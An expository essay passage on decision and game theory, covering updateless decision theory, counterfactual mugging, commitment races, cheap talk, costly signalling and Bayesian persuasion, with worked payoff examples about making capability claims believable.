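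Isaacs and Levinstein think evidential agents sometimes also pay for ignorance that doesn't benefit them. In their example, John's captors have tossed a coin to decide whether to torture him. They show him a light in each of two rounds and erase his memory in between. A red light is 90% likely if they will torture him and 10% likely if they won't. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make any later light red too. If he has a policy of paying, red is weaker evidence of torture, so his estimate of the chance of torture when he sees red drops from 90% to somewhere between 50% and 90%. An evidential agent therefore pays, even though paying doesn't affect whether he is tortured, while causal and functional agents don't pay. The calculation depends on contested views about how to reason after memory loss, but the example shows the difference between refusing information because doing so is useful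 and refusing it only to avoid bad news.

### Why keep to the policy afterwards?

The hardest cases for updateless agents are those in which they have already learned that following their policy will leave them worse off. *Timeline of decision theory* credits Vladimir Nesov with introducing one of these, Counterfactual Mugging, in March 2009. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you, say, $1,000, but only if you would have paid on tails. A policy of paying is worth $450 on average before the toss, but once you see tails, paying just loses you $100. According to the wiki article *Updateless Decision Theory*, causal and evidential agents refuse at that point, even though they would have agreed to pay if asked beforehand.

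Such an agent has a reason to change its own decision rule before the coin lands. Updateless agents have less reason to do so, which is part of why they appeal to people who want to predict what a system will do once it could have modified itself. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) work out conditions under which various updateless agents would keep their own rule.

In defence of functional decision theory, Demski had suggested judging agents by how well they do according to their prior. The philosopher William MacAskill doubts that this is the right standard. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but have now tried both and prefer hummus. By your prior, avocado is still the better choice. An updateless agent can answer that the best policy in advance was to try both and then eat whichever it liked more. This answers the sandwich example, but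 it doesn't explain why someone who has seen the coin land tails should care about the $1,000 they would have won on heads.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests that an agent who pays after tails is cooperating with its past self, which is something like keeping a promise. This makes paying less strange, though people who never made the promise may feel no obligation to pay.

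Demski himself thinks an agent should sometimes give up its prior. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) describes the predictor returning a week later with the same request, about the same coin toss. The prior still gives heads a probability of one half, so the calculation gives the same result and the agent pays again. It could keep paying $100 a week indefinitely because of a coin it saw land tails long ago.

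### Commitment races

An agent that gains by committing before others do has a reason to commit before it has thought things through. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that this is a trap for agents that judge acts only by their expected consequences. Such agents will threaten anyone they expect to give in, and will give in to any credible threat themselves, so whichever commits first can coerce the others. Kokotajlo uses "first" to mean before learning of the other's commitment, which need not be earlier in time.

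Suppose Alice knows that one driver in five has already committed to going straight, but can't yet tell which. If she commits now, she gets 4 from the drivers who haven't committed and crashes with those who have, for an average of 3.2. If she finds out first, she can yield to the committed drivers and get 1 from them. But while she is finding out, an uncommitted driver will commit with probability *t*, and she would then have to yield to him too. Waiting gives her an average of 3.4 − 2.4*t*, so she should commit without finding out if *t* is more than one in twelve.

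The pressure to commit blindly depends heavily on how bad a crash is. If each driver lost 10 in a crash, committing blindly would be worth only 1.2, and she should wait unless *t* were above eleven in twelve. The possibility of a terrible outcome for both sides therefore gives agents a reason to be careful, as long as they know about it.

Agents' commitments often conflict because the agents made them before they understood what others would want. In Kokotajlo's example, two artificial agents each resolve to punish bullying but have different ideas of what it is. Suppose they can share 100, but the second has no use for more than 50. The *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximises the product of their gains, gives them 50 each. The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, which gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, gives the first about 67 and the second about 33. If the first insists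 on 67 and the second insists on 50, they fight, though both think they are being reasonable.

Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents who foresee this problem may commit while they are still ignorant, because each gains by committing sooner, although all would gain by learning more first. He also thinks artificial agents could make drastic commitments more easily than people can, by altering their own code. He isn't certain the problem is serious. When he first heard of updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he was later glad he'd had no way to bind himself.

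### Letting a policy change

Macé and colleagues try to keep the benefits of a fixed policy without holding agents to whatever they believed when they adopted it. In their version of Chicken, it has never occurred to Alice that the other driver might be reckless and go straight whatever her policy is. She thinks of this only when she sees him go straight.

A *closed-minded* agent sticks to its original policy, while an *open-minded* one asks what prior it should have started with, had it been aware of everything it is aware of now. It then chooses, from the policies consistent with its past actions, the one that is best under that prior. If Alice thinks she should have given reckless drivers a probability of 0.5, going straight was worth 2 in advance and yielding was worth 1, so she still goes straight, and crashes if he is reckless. If she thinks she should have given them 0.8, going straight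 was worth only 0.8, so she yields. An updateful Alice would yield in both cases.

Open-mindedness can be exploited. An ordinary driver who predicts that Alice will settle on 0.8 can deliberately go straight to make her think of the idea, and she then gets 1 instead of 4. Macé and colleagues consider a rule against any revision that exposes the agent to this, but reject it because it gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation. If Alice endorses her revised prior, she should accept the policy that follows from it. But other agents may then compete to influence what occurs to her, and the race could start again.

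It is also unclear what the revised prior should be. *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows* (2022), by Richard Pettigrew, finds that the arguments for a single rule for responding to evidence support several different rules for responding to new awareness, some of which seem too weak and others too strong. Alice would hold firm under a rule that gave her a revised prior of 0.5, but yield under one that gave her 0.8.

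Demski makes a more specific proposal in *Geometric UDT* (2025). The agent divides its prior into hypotheses and works out how well an updateful policy would do under each. It then chooses the policy that maximises the product of the gains over that baseline, as if the hypotheses were parties to a bargain. The result seems to depend on how the agent divides its prior. If "the coin landed tails" is a hypothesis of its own, paying the predictor does worse than the baseline under that hypothesis, so the agent wouldn't pay. If every hypothesis leaves the coin undecided, the agent pays.

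Another suggestion is to update on computations but not on observations. The agent would keep to its policy whatever it saw, but would revise it when it worked something out. It would then never have a reason to avoid thinking, and could still do well in Newcomb's problem. But an agent can sometimes learn of a rival's commitment by reasoning alone. If Alice works out that the other driver is bound to go straight, she will yield, just as if she had seen him do it. Supporters accept some such losses in exchange for clear thinking. Philosophers also dispute whether observation and reasoning can be sharply separated.

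### Choosing what to ignore

Under any of these proposals, the agent has to decide which information its actions will depend on. If it decides after considering all the information, others can influence the decision by controlling what it finds out. If it decides beforehand, it relies on a prior that may leave out something important. No procedure avoids this trade-off for every possible prior.

Defenders of updatelessness reply that the agent never needs to fear information, because its policy can include the right response to it. This is true if the agent's prior is good enough to identify that response. But two agents with different priors can still adopt policies that clash, even when each policy is the best one according to its agent's prior.

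A more practical reply is that a policy can deter pressure by resisting it only some of the time. Alice could swerve if the other driver swerves, and go straight slightly more than a quarter of the time if he goes straight. He would then average just under 3 by going straight, so he does better to swerve and get 3.

| Alice's policy | Against a driver who responds to it | Against a reckless driver |
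|---|---|---|
| Always go straight | 4 | 0 |
| Go straight in reply just over a quarter of the time | 3 | about 0.75 |
| Do whatever is best at the time | 1 | 1 |

The same approach limits the damage when agents disagree about fairness. The second agent in the bargaining example could accept 33 slightly less than three quarters of the time. The first would then average just under 50 by insisting on 67, so it gains nothing by being unfair, and the two still reach a deal most of the time instead of never. Agents still have to choose such a policy in advance, but a mistaken choice does them much less harm.

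### The other side has to know

A fixed policy helps an agent only by changing what others do, so they have to know about it. Macé and colleagues therefore say that the advantage in a commitment race goes to agents that are *known* to be updateless. Suppose the other driver can't read Alice's policy. He thinks she has committed to going straight with probability *k*, and that if she hasn't, she will do the opposite of whatever he does. Swerving gets him 1, and going straight gets him 4(1 − *k*) on average, so he swerves only if *k* is above 3/4. If *k* is lower, he goes straight, and if Alice has committed, she crashes. She would have done better without the commitment, because she could have swerved and got 1.

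Disclosure works the same way. In the four-level example, where proving a level reduces the holder's payoff by 0.3, holders average about 2.28 once the unravelling is complete. If a holder committed to never proving anything before it learned its level, and the rival knew this, its silence would reveal nothing and it would average 2.5. But a rival that didn't know of the policy would take the silence as a sign of the lowest level and concede only 1. A holder at level 4 would also have to pass up the 3.7 it could get by proving its level, so the rival has good reason to doubt that it would keep to the policy.

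Conversely, if others wrongly believe that an agent has committed, it gets the benefit without the risk. If the other driver swerves because he thinks Alice is bound to go straight, she gets 4 whether or not she is bound. Every driver therefore has a reason to claim to have thrown away the steering wheel.

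## Why an unsupported claim may not be believed

If a driver in a game of chicken has a reason to claim to have thrown away the steering wheel whether or not it is true, the other driver learns nothing from the claim. An agent that announces a capability without proving it has the same problem, and sceptics conclude that such an announcement often changes nothing.

If the rival believed anyone who said "I have it", both types of holder would say so, since both want the rival to hold back. A rival with a prior of 0.2 should therefore keep its estimate at 0.2 after hearing the claim, and challenge.

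The claim would deter the rival if half of the incapable holders kept quiet. Out of ten holders, the two capable ones and four of the eight incapable ones would then make the claim. This would raise the rival's estimate that a claimant is capable to 1/3, and the rival would hold back. But each of the four quiet holders would get −1 when it could get 3 by speaking, so they have no reason to stay quiet.

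Baliga and Morris (2002), in *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk*, prove this for a class of games. Talk has no effect in any equilibrium if only the speaker has private information, the listener has two possible responses, and every type of speaker prefers the same one. If one message got the preferred response more often than another, every type would send only that message. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a model of conflict, even if both sides talk for several rounds.

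The proof doesn't depend on how much each type gains. An incapable holder gains 4 if the rival believes the claim and a capable one gains 2, but talk would still fail completely if the incapable holder gained only 0.01. The amounts matter if making the claim reduces the holder's payoff. If it reduced the payoff by 3, for example, only incapable holders would still gain from making the claim, so a remedy has to reduce their payoff more than that of capable holders.

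Talk can't start the unravelling in the four-level example either, because every holder would say it was at level 4.

### Talk that everyone ignores

Unsupported claims are sometimes believed, because speakers don't always want to lie. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes an employer who must choose a job for Sally without knowing her ability, which is equally likely to be high or low.

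| | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| Sally has high ability | Sally 2, employer 1 | both 0 |
| Sally has low ability | both 0 | Sally 1, employer 3 |

Sally can tell the employer how able she is. If she lied, she would end up in a job that didn't suit her, so the employer can believe her. But suppose the demanding job is better paid, and Sally gets 2 from it even if her ability is low. She will then claim high ability whatever her ability is, so the employer will ignore the claim and give her the undemanding job, which is worth 1.5 to the employer on average, compared with 0.5 for the demanding one.

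Even in the first version, the employer might ignore Sally. She would then have no reason to choose her words carefully, and if her words have nothing to do with her ability, the employer is right to ignore them. Economists call this a *babbling equilibrium*, and every game of unsupported claims has one. So talk can fail because the speaker has too strong a motive to lie, as in the holder's case, or because the listener ignores what the speaker says.

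Farrell and Rabin doubt that people who share a language would treat a speaker's claim as meaningless. Listeners usually start from the ordinary meaning of what they hear, then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. On this view, a listener who hears "my ability is high" may disbelieve it, but will still take it as a claim about the speaker's ability.

Other economists have looked for formal reasons to expect informative talk. *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) shows that players can reach an informative equilibrium if they discard inferior strategies or learn by responding to what others have done. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (2025) proposes a test that favours the informative equilibrium in one of Farrell's examples and the babbling equilibrium in another. These results don't help the holder at a prior of 0.2, because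 its game has no informative equilibrium.

### When the speaker wants to exaggerate only a little

Many speakers are between the two Sallys. They want the listener to overrate them, but not by too much. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what such a speaker can communicate.

Suppose Sally's ability is a number *t* between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The employer chooses *a*, how demanding her job will be. The employer loses (*a* − *t*)², so it wants the job to match her ability. Sally loses (*a* − *t* − *b*)², so she wants a job more demanding than her ability by a fixed amount *b*, perhaps because it pays more. Both know *b*.

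The employer can't rely on a precise claim about her ability. If it believes her, she will overstate her ability by *b*. If it subtracts *b* to correct for this, she will overstate it by 2*b*, and so on.

Vague claims can work, because they limit how she can exaggerate. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium the speaker in effect reports only which of several intervals the truth is in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, and repaired it.) Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, derives the boundaries for this case. When the employer hears an interval, it chooses the midpoint. If Sally's ability is exactly on the boundary between two intervals, she must be indifferent between reporting one and reporting the other. Her favourite job, *b* above the boundary, must therefore be halfway between the two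 midpoints. If the boundaries are *t*₀ = 0, *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on up to 1, this means that:

*t*ₙ₊₁ = 2*t*ₙ − *t*ₙ₋₁ + 4*b*

Each interval is therefore 4*b* longer than the one below it. If there are *N* intervals and the lowest has length *L*, their lengths add up to *NL* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, which has to equal 1. Since *L* must be greater than zero, Sally can have *N* distinguishable messages only if:

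2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1

If *b* is 0.1, the left side is 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three, so Sally can have at most two. The lowest interval then has length 0.3. She says "low" and gets a job at 0.15 if her ability is below 0.3, or says "high" and gets a job at 0.65 if it is above 0.3. If her ability is 0.2, she would like a job at 0.3, but she can only choose between 0.15 and 0.65. Because 0.15 is closer, she tells the truth.

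With *b* at 0.01 she could have seven messages. At 0.25 or more, she can't convey anything.

| With *b* = 0.1 | Employer's average loss | Sally's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Employer learns nothing | 0.083 | 0.093 |
| Sally has two messages | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| Employer learns her exact ability | 0 | 0.010 |

Sally would do best on average if she were unable to exaggerate. The employer expects her to exaggerate and adjusts for it, so she gains nothing from it overall, and because it forces her to be vague, she ends up in jobs that fit her badly.

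In this model, there is also reason to doubt that the employer would ignore Sally. If the employer ignored her, it would choose 0.5 for everyone. With an ability of 0, Sally would like a job at 0.1, so she would rather admit her ability and get 0 than be given 0.5. The employer has little reason to doubt this admission, because she usually wants to seem better than she is. With two messages she gets 0.15, which is closer to 0.1 than 0 is, so she no longer wants to admit her ability. Wolitzky reports a proof by Chen, Kartik and Sobel that, in this example, only the equilibrium with the most messages leaves her with no wish to do so.

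The holder in the running example has no such limit on how far it would like to exaggerate, because seeming too capable never harms it. A holder might have a limit if seeming very strong would provoke an attack, as it can for Fearon's rising state.

### Comparisons instead of boasts

A speaker who always wants the same thing can sometimes still inform a listener by comparing options. In an example that Wolitzky takes from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller has two products and a buyer will take at most one. The buyer also has an alternative, whose value only the buyer knows. The products and the alternative are each worth between 0 and 1 to the buyer, with all values equally likely. If the seller praises both products, the buyer learns nothing and buys half the time. If the seller says which one is better, the buyer can expect that product to be worth 2/3, and buys two thirds of the time.

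The seller earns the same from either product, so it has no reason to name the wrong one and no strong reason to name the right one. Even a slight private preference for selling one of them might determine what it said. Baliga and Morris likewise found a game with three responses in which talk is informative even though every type ranks the responses in the same order, but they call the result very fragile.

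### Announcing what one will do

An agent can also make claims about its intentions, and these claims differ from claims about facts because the speaker can still make them true. Farrell and Rabin call such a claim *self-signalling* if the speaker would want the listener to believe it only if it were true, and *self-committing* if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it.

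The difference matters in a game about two hunters, known as the stag hunt.

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis hunts stag | both 9 | Artemis 0, Calliope 8 |
| Artemis hunts rabbits | Artemis 8, Calliope 0 | both 7 |

Calliope and Artemis do best if both hunt stag, but hunting stag is risky. Calliope should do it only if she thinks there is more than a 7/8 chance that Artemis will too. Suppose Artemis says she will hunt stag. Her claim is self-committing, because if Calliope believes it and hunts stag, Artemis gets 9 by keeping her word and 8 by breaking it. But the claim isn't self-signalling, because even if Artemis means to hunt rabbits, she wants Calliope to hunt stag so that she gets 8 instead of 7.

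Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that an agreement to hunt stag tells neither hunter what the other will do. Suppose Artemis doubts that her words count for much, and thinks Calliope is equally likely to hunt either animal. Hunting rabbits is then worth 7.5 to her and hunting stag only 4.5, so she will hunt rabbits. She will still say "stag", just as she would if she meant it, because saying so might make Calliope a little more likely to hunt stag.

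Farrell and Rabin accept that the argument has force, but suspect that talking would do a good deal to get both hunters to hunt stag. Farrell had suggested in 1988 that the effect of talking depends on whether Artemis chooses before or after she speaks. If she chooses first, she will say "stag" whatever she chose. If she speaks first, her choice can depend on how she expects Calliope to react. If she expects Calliope to believe her, she will hunt stag, so Calliope would be right to believe her. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, points out that both views are consistent and that the answer depends on what the players believe about each other. His own experiment broadly favoured Farrell's view.

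Theorists have since derived both answers from different assumptions. Schlag and Vida (2020), in *Believing When Credible*, assume that the listener believes a statement whenever it and everything else the speaker might have said could be true in equilibrium. Artemis could say "stag" or "rabbits" and then hunt what she named, so Calliope believes her and both hunt stag. If Artemis has already chosen what to hunt, her words have no effect under the same assumption.

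Lo (2007), in *Language and Coordination Games*, assumes only that the players share a language and discard any strategy that is never better than some other strategy and sometimes worse. In a similar game about investment, every speaker then says "invest", including those who won't, so a pessimistic listener still has no reason to invest. A common language therefore isn't enough to make the promise believable. The listener also has to start with some trust in the speaker, which Schlag and Vida assume and Aumann does not.

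The two properties can be checked for other statements too, including the driver's announcement in Chicken.

| Statement | Would the speaker want belief only if it was true? | Would the speaker carry it out if believed? |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm going to the Italian restaurant", to a friend who wants to eat together | yes | yes |
| "I'm going to hunt stag" | no | yes |
| "I'm going straight", in Chicken | no | yes |
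| "I'll work hard", when each partner gains by slacking | no | no |
| "I have the capability", from the holder | no | does not apply |

A driver who plans to swerve still wants the other driver to think she will go straight, because being believed raises her payoff from 1 to 3. If both drivers announce that they are going straight, their announcements also cancel each other out.

A statement that fails the first test can still do harm or good. In Farrell and Rabin's example, one of two competing firms proposes that both cut their output. In the duopoly described earlier, a firm that kept making 4 while its competitor cut back to 3 would earn 20 instead of 16, so it would propose the cut whether or not it planned to cut its own output. Antitrust law nonetheless forbids competitors to discuss prices. Farrell and Rabin think experiments generally support the law, and they warn against assuming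 that such talk is harmless.

### The honest agent whom nobody believes

A capable holder that tells the truth but isn't believed loses the 2 it would have gained from being recognised as capable, even though neither it nor the rival has made a mistake.

A small incentive to mislead can cause a much larger loss. Baliga and Morris describe two firms deciding whether to invest. Investing costs the second firm 90 and the first firm either 90 (with probability 0.8) or 110. A firm that invests gets back 100 if the other also invests and nothing otherwise. Each firm also gains 1 whenever the other invests. The second firm should therefore invest only if it is at least 90% sure that the first will.

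If the first firm has low costs, it would like to say so and invest, which would give each firm 11. But a firm with high costs would make the same claim, because it gains 1 if the other firm invests, even though it will never invest itself. The claim therefore leaves the second firm's estimate at 80%, and neither firm invests. Two honest firms each get 0 instead of 11 because a dishonest one could have gained 1 by lying.

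If each firm instead lost 1 when the other invested, a high-cost firm would have no reason to lie. The low-cost firm could then tell the truth, the second firm would believe it, and each would get 9. Both firms do better in this version, even though investment is worth less to them.

Insisting doesn't help the honest agent, because a dishonest one can insist too. If the rival believed any holder that repeated the claim ten times, incapable holders would repeat it ten times. The same is true of sounding confident or explaining at length why the rival ought to believe the claim. Each of these would raise the rival's estimate only if incapable holders were less likely to do it, and they have no reason to hold back when they lose nothing by doing it. Baliga and Morris found a case where talk still works even though everyone wants the other side to invest, but it requires both sides to have private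 information and to speak.

The holder's own honesty doesn't help either if the rival can't see it, but honesty among incapable holders would. Suppose some incapable holders admit on principle that they have nothing. If 40% do, a claim raises the rival's estimate to about 0.29, and the rival still challenges. If 60% do, a claim raises the estimate to about 0.38, and the rival doesn't challenge anyone who makes it. Each honest incapable holder then gets −1, when it could have had 3 by making the claim. Farrell and Rabin observe that people seem to lie less than game theory predicts, so real people's claims may be more credible than claims in these models.

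### When silence does as well

At a prior of 0.2, a capable holder whose claims the rival ignores loses nothing by staying silent, since it gets 1 either way. Silence is riskier at a prior of 0.4, where the rival holds back from everyone. If holders customarily claim to be capable, the rival learns nothing from the claim, but it may take a silent holder for an incapable one and challenge it. Job applicants are in this position when they describe themselves as hard-working.

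A speaker sometimes does better by staying silent than by making a claim the listener would believe. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing, but the employer thinks each is equally likely to be the right one. If she tells the employer which it is, the employer will hire her for that task, and she gets 2 while the employer gets 5. If she says nothing, the employer does best to hire her as a manager and let her choose the task, which gives each of them 3. If the employer guessed the task instead, it would get only 1.5 on average.

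Unlike silence in the restaurant example, hers doesn't reveal what she knows, because she has the same reason to keep quiet whichever task is right. The game has an equilibrium in which she reveals the task, but the employer would have to interpret even "I won't tell you" as naming one of the two tasks. Farrell and Rabin consider that interpretation absurd when both people speak English.

Silence can also work when the listener already knows what the speaker would say. Schlag and Vida show that Artemis and Calliope will both hunt stag even if Artemis announces nothing, because Calliope knows that Artemis could have announced a plan to hunt stag and would have been believed.

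A vague claim can be more convincing than a precise one when the speaker wants to exaggerate only a little. Sally can convince the employer that her ability is above 0.3 even when she couldn't convince it that her ability is exactly 0.5. Vagueness doesn't help the holder at a prior of 0.2, because an incapable holder can also hint that it may have something the rival would regret facing.

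## What makes a claim believable

An agent that lacks a capability can make the same claims as one that has it, so the capable agent has to back its claims with something harder to copy. It might spend money, stake something it would lose if it were lying, take a test, point to its record, or offer evidence on terms that protect it. Each method works only if the rival also knows or does certain things, and an agent that overlooks this can waste money or effort on proof that convinces nobody.

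### Paying to be believed

Suppose a holder can back its claim by publicly burning a sum of money, and the rival holds back from anyone who does. A capable holder gains 2 from being believed, so it will burn at most 2. An incapable holder gains 4, so only a sum of at least 4 would deter it. Any sum a capable holder would burn is therefore too small to deter an incapable one, so burning money doesn't show which kind of holder is making the claim.

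It doesn't help if the rival holds back only some of the time. If it holds back from half of those who burn money, both gains halve, and the incapable holder still has more to gain.

The same expense can separate the two types if the capable holder has more at stake. In the earlier case, recognition was worth 103 to a holder that would be destroyed by using its own capability. Burning 5 would be convincing there, since no incapable holder would pay that much. Wasting money is good evidence of how much an agent cares about being believed, so it is poor evidence of ability when less able agents care just as much.

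A signal can make a claim believable if it is harder to send when the claim is false. Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) gives the best-known example. Some workers produce 1 and others produce 2, and employers can't tell them apart. Each unit of education costs a less productive worker 1 and a more productive worker 0.5, and teaches neither anything useful. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a standard amount of education and 1 to everyone else. If the standard is between 1 and 2 units, only the more productive workers will meet it, because it costs them less than the extra 1 they would earn and would cost the others more.

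Any education standard between 1 and 2 is an equilibrium, although a higher one wastes more and gives employers no extra information. Signalling can also leave both groups of workers worse off than if nobody signalled. If half of the workers are productive and employers ignore education, everyone earns 1.5. With a standard of 1.5, the productive workers are left with 1.25 after paying for their education, and the others get 1. Productive workers still have to get the education, because employers would assume that anyone without it is unproductive.

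*Signalling* (Rasmusen, 2005) states the general requirement that the agents' signalling costs differ. For the holder at a prior of 0.2, a demonstration must cost a capable holder at most 2 and an incapable one at least 4 to fake. If the costs are 0.5 and 5, a capable holder gets 2.5 by demonstrating and 1 otherwise. An incapable holder would get −2 by faking and gets −1 by staying silent, so it stays silent.

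If faking lowers a holder's payoff by only 3, a demonstration is still some evidence of capability. The rival can't hold back from everyone who demonstrates, because every incapable holder would then fake. In equilibrium, half of the incapable holders fake, which makes the rival indifferent between challenging and holding back, and it challenges a quarter of those who demonstrate. A capable holder's average payoff, net of its demonstration, is then 2. The rival averages 0.8, the same as without demonstrations.

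The rival also has to know what faking costs. Suppose faking costs 5, but the rival believes it costs 1. The rival will then expect many fakes and hold back from only a quarter of the holders that demonstrate. A capable holder gets 1 on average after its expenses, which is no better than if it had said nothing.

### Commitments that are costly to break

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways a leader can make a claim believable. One is to *sink costs*, for example by mobilising troops, which uses up money whatever happens next. The other is to *tie hands*, for example by making a public threat, so that voters will punish the leader for backing down. The leader loses nothing by making the threat if the other side gives way.

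In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either type of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. A leader who ties their hands loses nothing if the threat works, but finds it harder to back down if it doesn't. Fearon admits it is a puzzle why the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model doesn't seem to rule it out in every real case.

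Tying one's own hands can make a threat true. A leader who would rather back down than fight may prefer to fight once backing down would mean losing office. But a promise can't give someone an ability they lack, so tying hands has to work differently for claims about ability.

Suppose a holder can post a bond, which it forfeits to a third party if the rival challenges it and finds it incapable. A capable holder never loses the bond. But if the rival never challenged bonded holders, incapable holders would post bonds too, at no risk, so the rival has to challenge some bonded holders. In equilibrium, half of the incapable holders post a bond of size *b*, and the rival challenges bonded holders with probability 4/(4 + *b*), which is just often enough to make posting no better than silence for an incapable holder.

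| Size of the bond | Share of bonded holders the rival challenges | Capable holder gets |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 2.0 |
| 16 | 20% | 2.6 |
| 36 | 10% | 2.8 |

A capable holder does better with a bigger bond, because only a bluffing holder ever loses it, but does worse with a bigger bonfire. The bond requires more of the rival, which must be willing to challenge some holders that turn out to be capable and lose 4 each time, and it also requires someone to collect it.

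Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, points out that Fearon's two categories differ in two ways. Sunk costs fall in the present and don't depend on what the signaller does later, while tied hands impose a future cost that does. Treating the timing of a cost separately from its dependence on later actions gives two more categories.

| | Cost is the same whatever the signaller does later | Cost depends on what the signaller does later |
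|---|---|---|
| Signaller pays now | sunk costs | reducible costs |
| Signaller pays later | instalment costs | tied hands |

A government that builds a military base abroad cannot recover the cost of construction, and it then pays the running costs in instalments. If it could close the base cheaply, its ally cannot be sure that it will keep paying, so the government sometimes needs to back the instalments with a further commitment. A *reducible cost* is one that the signaller incurs now and can offset by doing what it said it would do. Quek's example is a student who takes graduate courses early to show that she is serious about a doctorate. The courses are less of a sacrifice if she goes on to the doctorate.

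The holder can also show that it is capable by buying something only a capable holder can use. Suppose it buys equipment for 5. A capable holder can save 4 by using the equipment in its ordinary work, so its net cost is 1, while an incapable holder has no use for it and loses the full 5. The purchase therefore separates the two types, whereas burning 5 would cost both the same. This works only if the rival understands the equipment well enough to know who could use it.

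Most real signals combine several of these costs. Fearon thought there were few pure examples of sunk costs. Mobilising troops, for example, costs money but can also tie a leader's hands.

### Tests that sometimes err

A demonstration that no incapable holder could ever give is the full proof that starts unravelling. Most tests are less reliable. Suppose a capable holder always passes and an incapable one passes with probability *f*. After a pass, the rival's estimate that the holder is capable is:

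*p* = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8*f*)

This reaches 1/3, the level at which the rival holds back, when *f* is at most 0.5.

| Chance that an incapable holder passes | Rival's estimate after a pass | Rival's response to a pass | Average for all holders | Average for the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | holds back | −0.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | holds back | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | holds back | 1.4 | 0.8 |
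| 0.6 | 0.29 | challenges | −0.6 | 0.8 |

A capable holder gets 3 from any test in the first three rows, so it doesn't need a very good test. It can also combine weak tests. If incapable holders pass a test 70% of the time, one pass isn't enough, but two are, because an incapable holder would pass both only 49% of the time. This assumes the two results are independent. If the same trick lets an incapable holder pass both tests, the second pass adds no evidence.

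Hidden attempts make a pass less convincing. An incapable holder with a 20% chance of passing each time has a 49% chance of passing at least once in three tries and a 59% chance in four. A pass that would convince the rival on a first attempt is weak evidence if the holder might have taken the test four times and shown only its best result. The rival needs to know both how hard the test is and how many times the holder took it.

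### Choosing the test in advance

The averages in the table also show why an agent might prefer an unreliable test. A holder that doesn't yet know its type expects −0.6 with no test, −0.2 with a perfect test, and 1.4 with a test that half of incapable holders pass. With that last test, the rival holds back 60% of the time, although only 20% of holders are capable.

No test can make a rival that uses Bayes' rule hold back with probability greater than 0.6. The rival's estimates, averaged over the test's possible results, must equal its prior of 0.2. It holds back only when its estimate is at least 1/3, so if it holds back with probability *h*, those cases alone contribute at least *h*/3 to the average. Since the average is 0.2, *h* can be at most 0.6.

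*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies this problem in general. In its opening example, a prosecutor chooses what investigation to carry out and must by law report the result in full. The judge starts with a 30% estimate that the defendant is guilty and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A perfect investigation would lead to conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor can raise this to 60% by choosing an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge knows how the investigation was designed and still has no reason to ignore the result.

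Kamenica and Gentzkow show that two features of this example hold generally. When the listener does what the sender least wants, she is certain it is the right response, as she is in the example when the holder fails the test and must be incapable. When the evidence leaves her unsure, the sender has designed it to make her indifferent between two responses. Persuasion helps the sender only when the listener wouldn't already do what the sender wants. At a prior of 0.4 she already does, so no test can help the holder.

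Because the best test only just persuades the rival, a small error about the rival's prior can make it fail. If the prior is really 0.15, a test that half of incapable holders pass leaves the rival's estimate at 0.26, and it challenges everyone. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a prosecutor who doesn't know the judge's prior and knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. If the judge thought guilt and innocence equally likely at every conviction and was certain of innocence at every acquittal, the prior probability of guilt would be 20%. If the judge was certain of guilt at every conviction and nearly undecided at every acquittal, it would be close to 70%. A holder with similar doubts should choose a stricter test than the one in the table. To persuade the rival at any prior down to 0.1, it needs a test that at most 22% of incapable holders pass. If the prior is in fact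 0.2, the rival then holds back 38% of the time instead of 60%.

The rival must also gain something from reading the test results, so the holder has to leave it some of the benefit. Under the holder's favourite test, the rival's average payoff is 0.8, the same as if it ignored the test and challenged everyone. If reading the results lowers the rival's payoff by 0.1, it will read them only if the test is strict enough to make up for that, which means incapable holders must pass less than about 44% of the time.

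The strongest assumption is that the holder can't tamper with the result. Before the test, the holder wants a failure to count, because otherwise a pass would mean nothing, but after failing it would like to hide or change the result. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies reports that are only partly protected from this tampering. In its example, a central bank sometimes publishes its official report and sometimes whatever the country's leader wants. If the bank is fully credible, the outcome is the same as in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model.

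Suppose the holder can dictate the tester's report with probability *c*. An incapable holder then passes whenever it dictates the report, and sometimes when it doesn't. If *c* is 0.1, the holder can compensate by choosing a slightly stricter test, which incapable holders pass without influence 44% of the time instead of 50%. If *c* is above 0.5, even a perfect test is useless, because more than half of incapable holders will pass through influence alone. The tester can therefore be somewhat corruptible, but the rival has to know roughly how corruptible it is.

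### A record of accuracy

When agents meet repeatedly, a claim can be believable without proof at the time, because the speaker could lose future credibility if caught lying. Suppose the holder has a 20% chance each year of having a new capability that lasts only for that year, and it announces whether it has one. The rival believes these announcements until it catches the holder in a lie, and then never believes them again.

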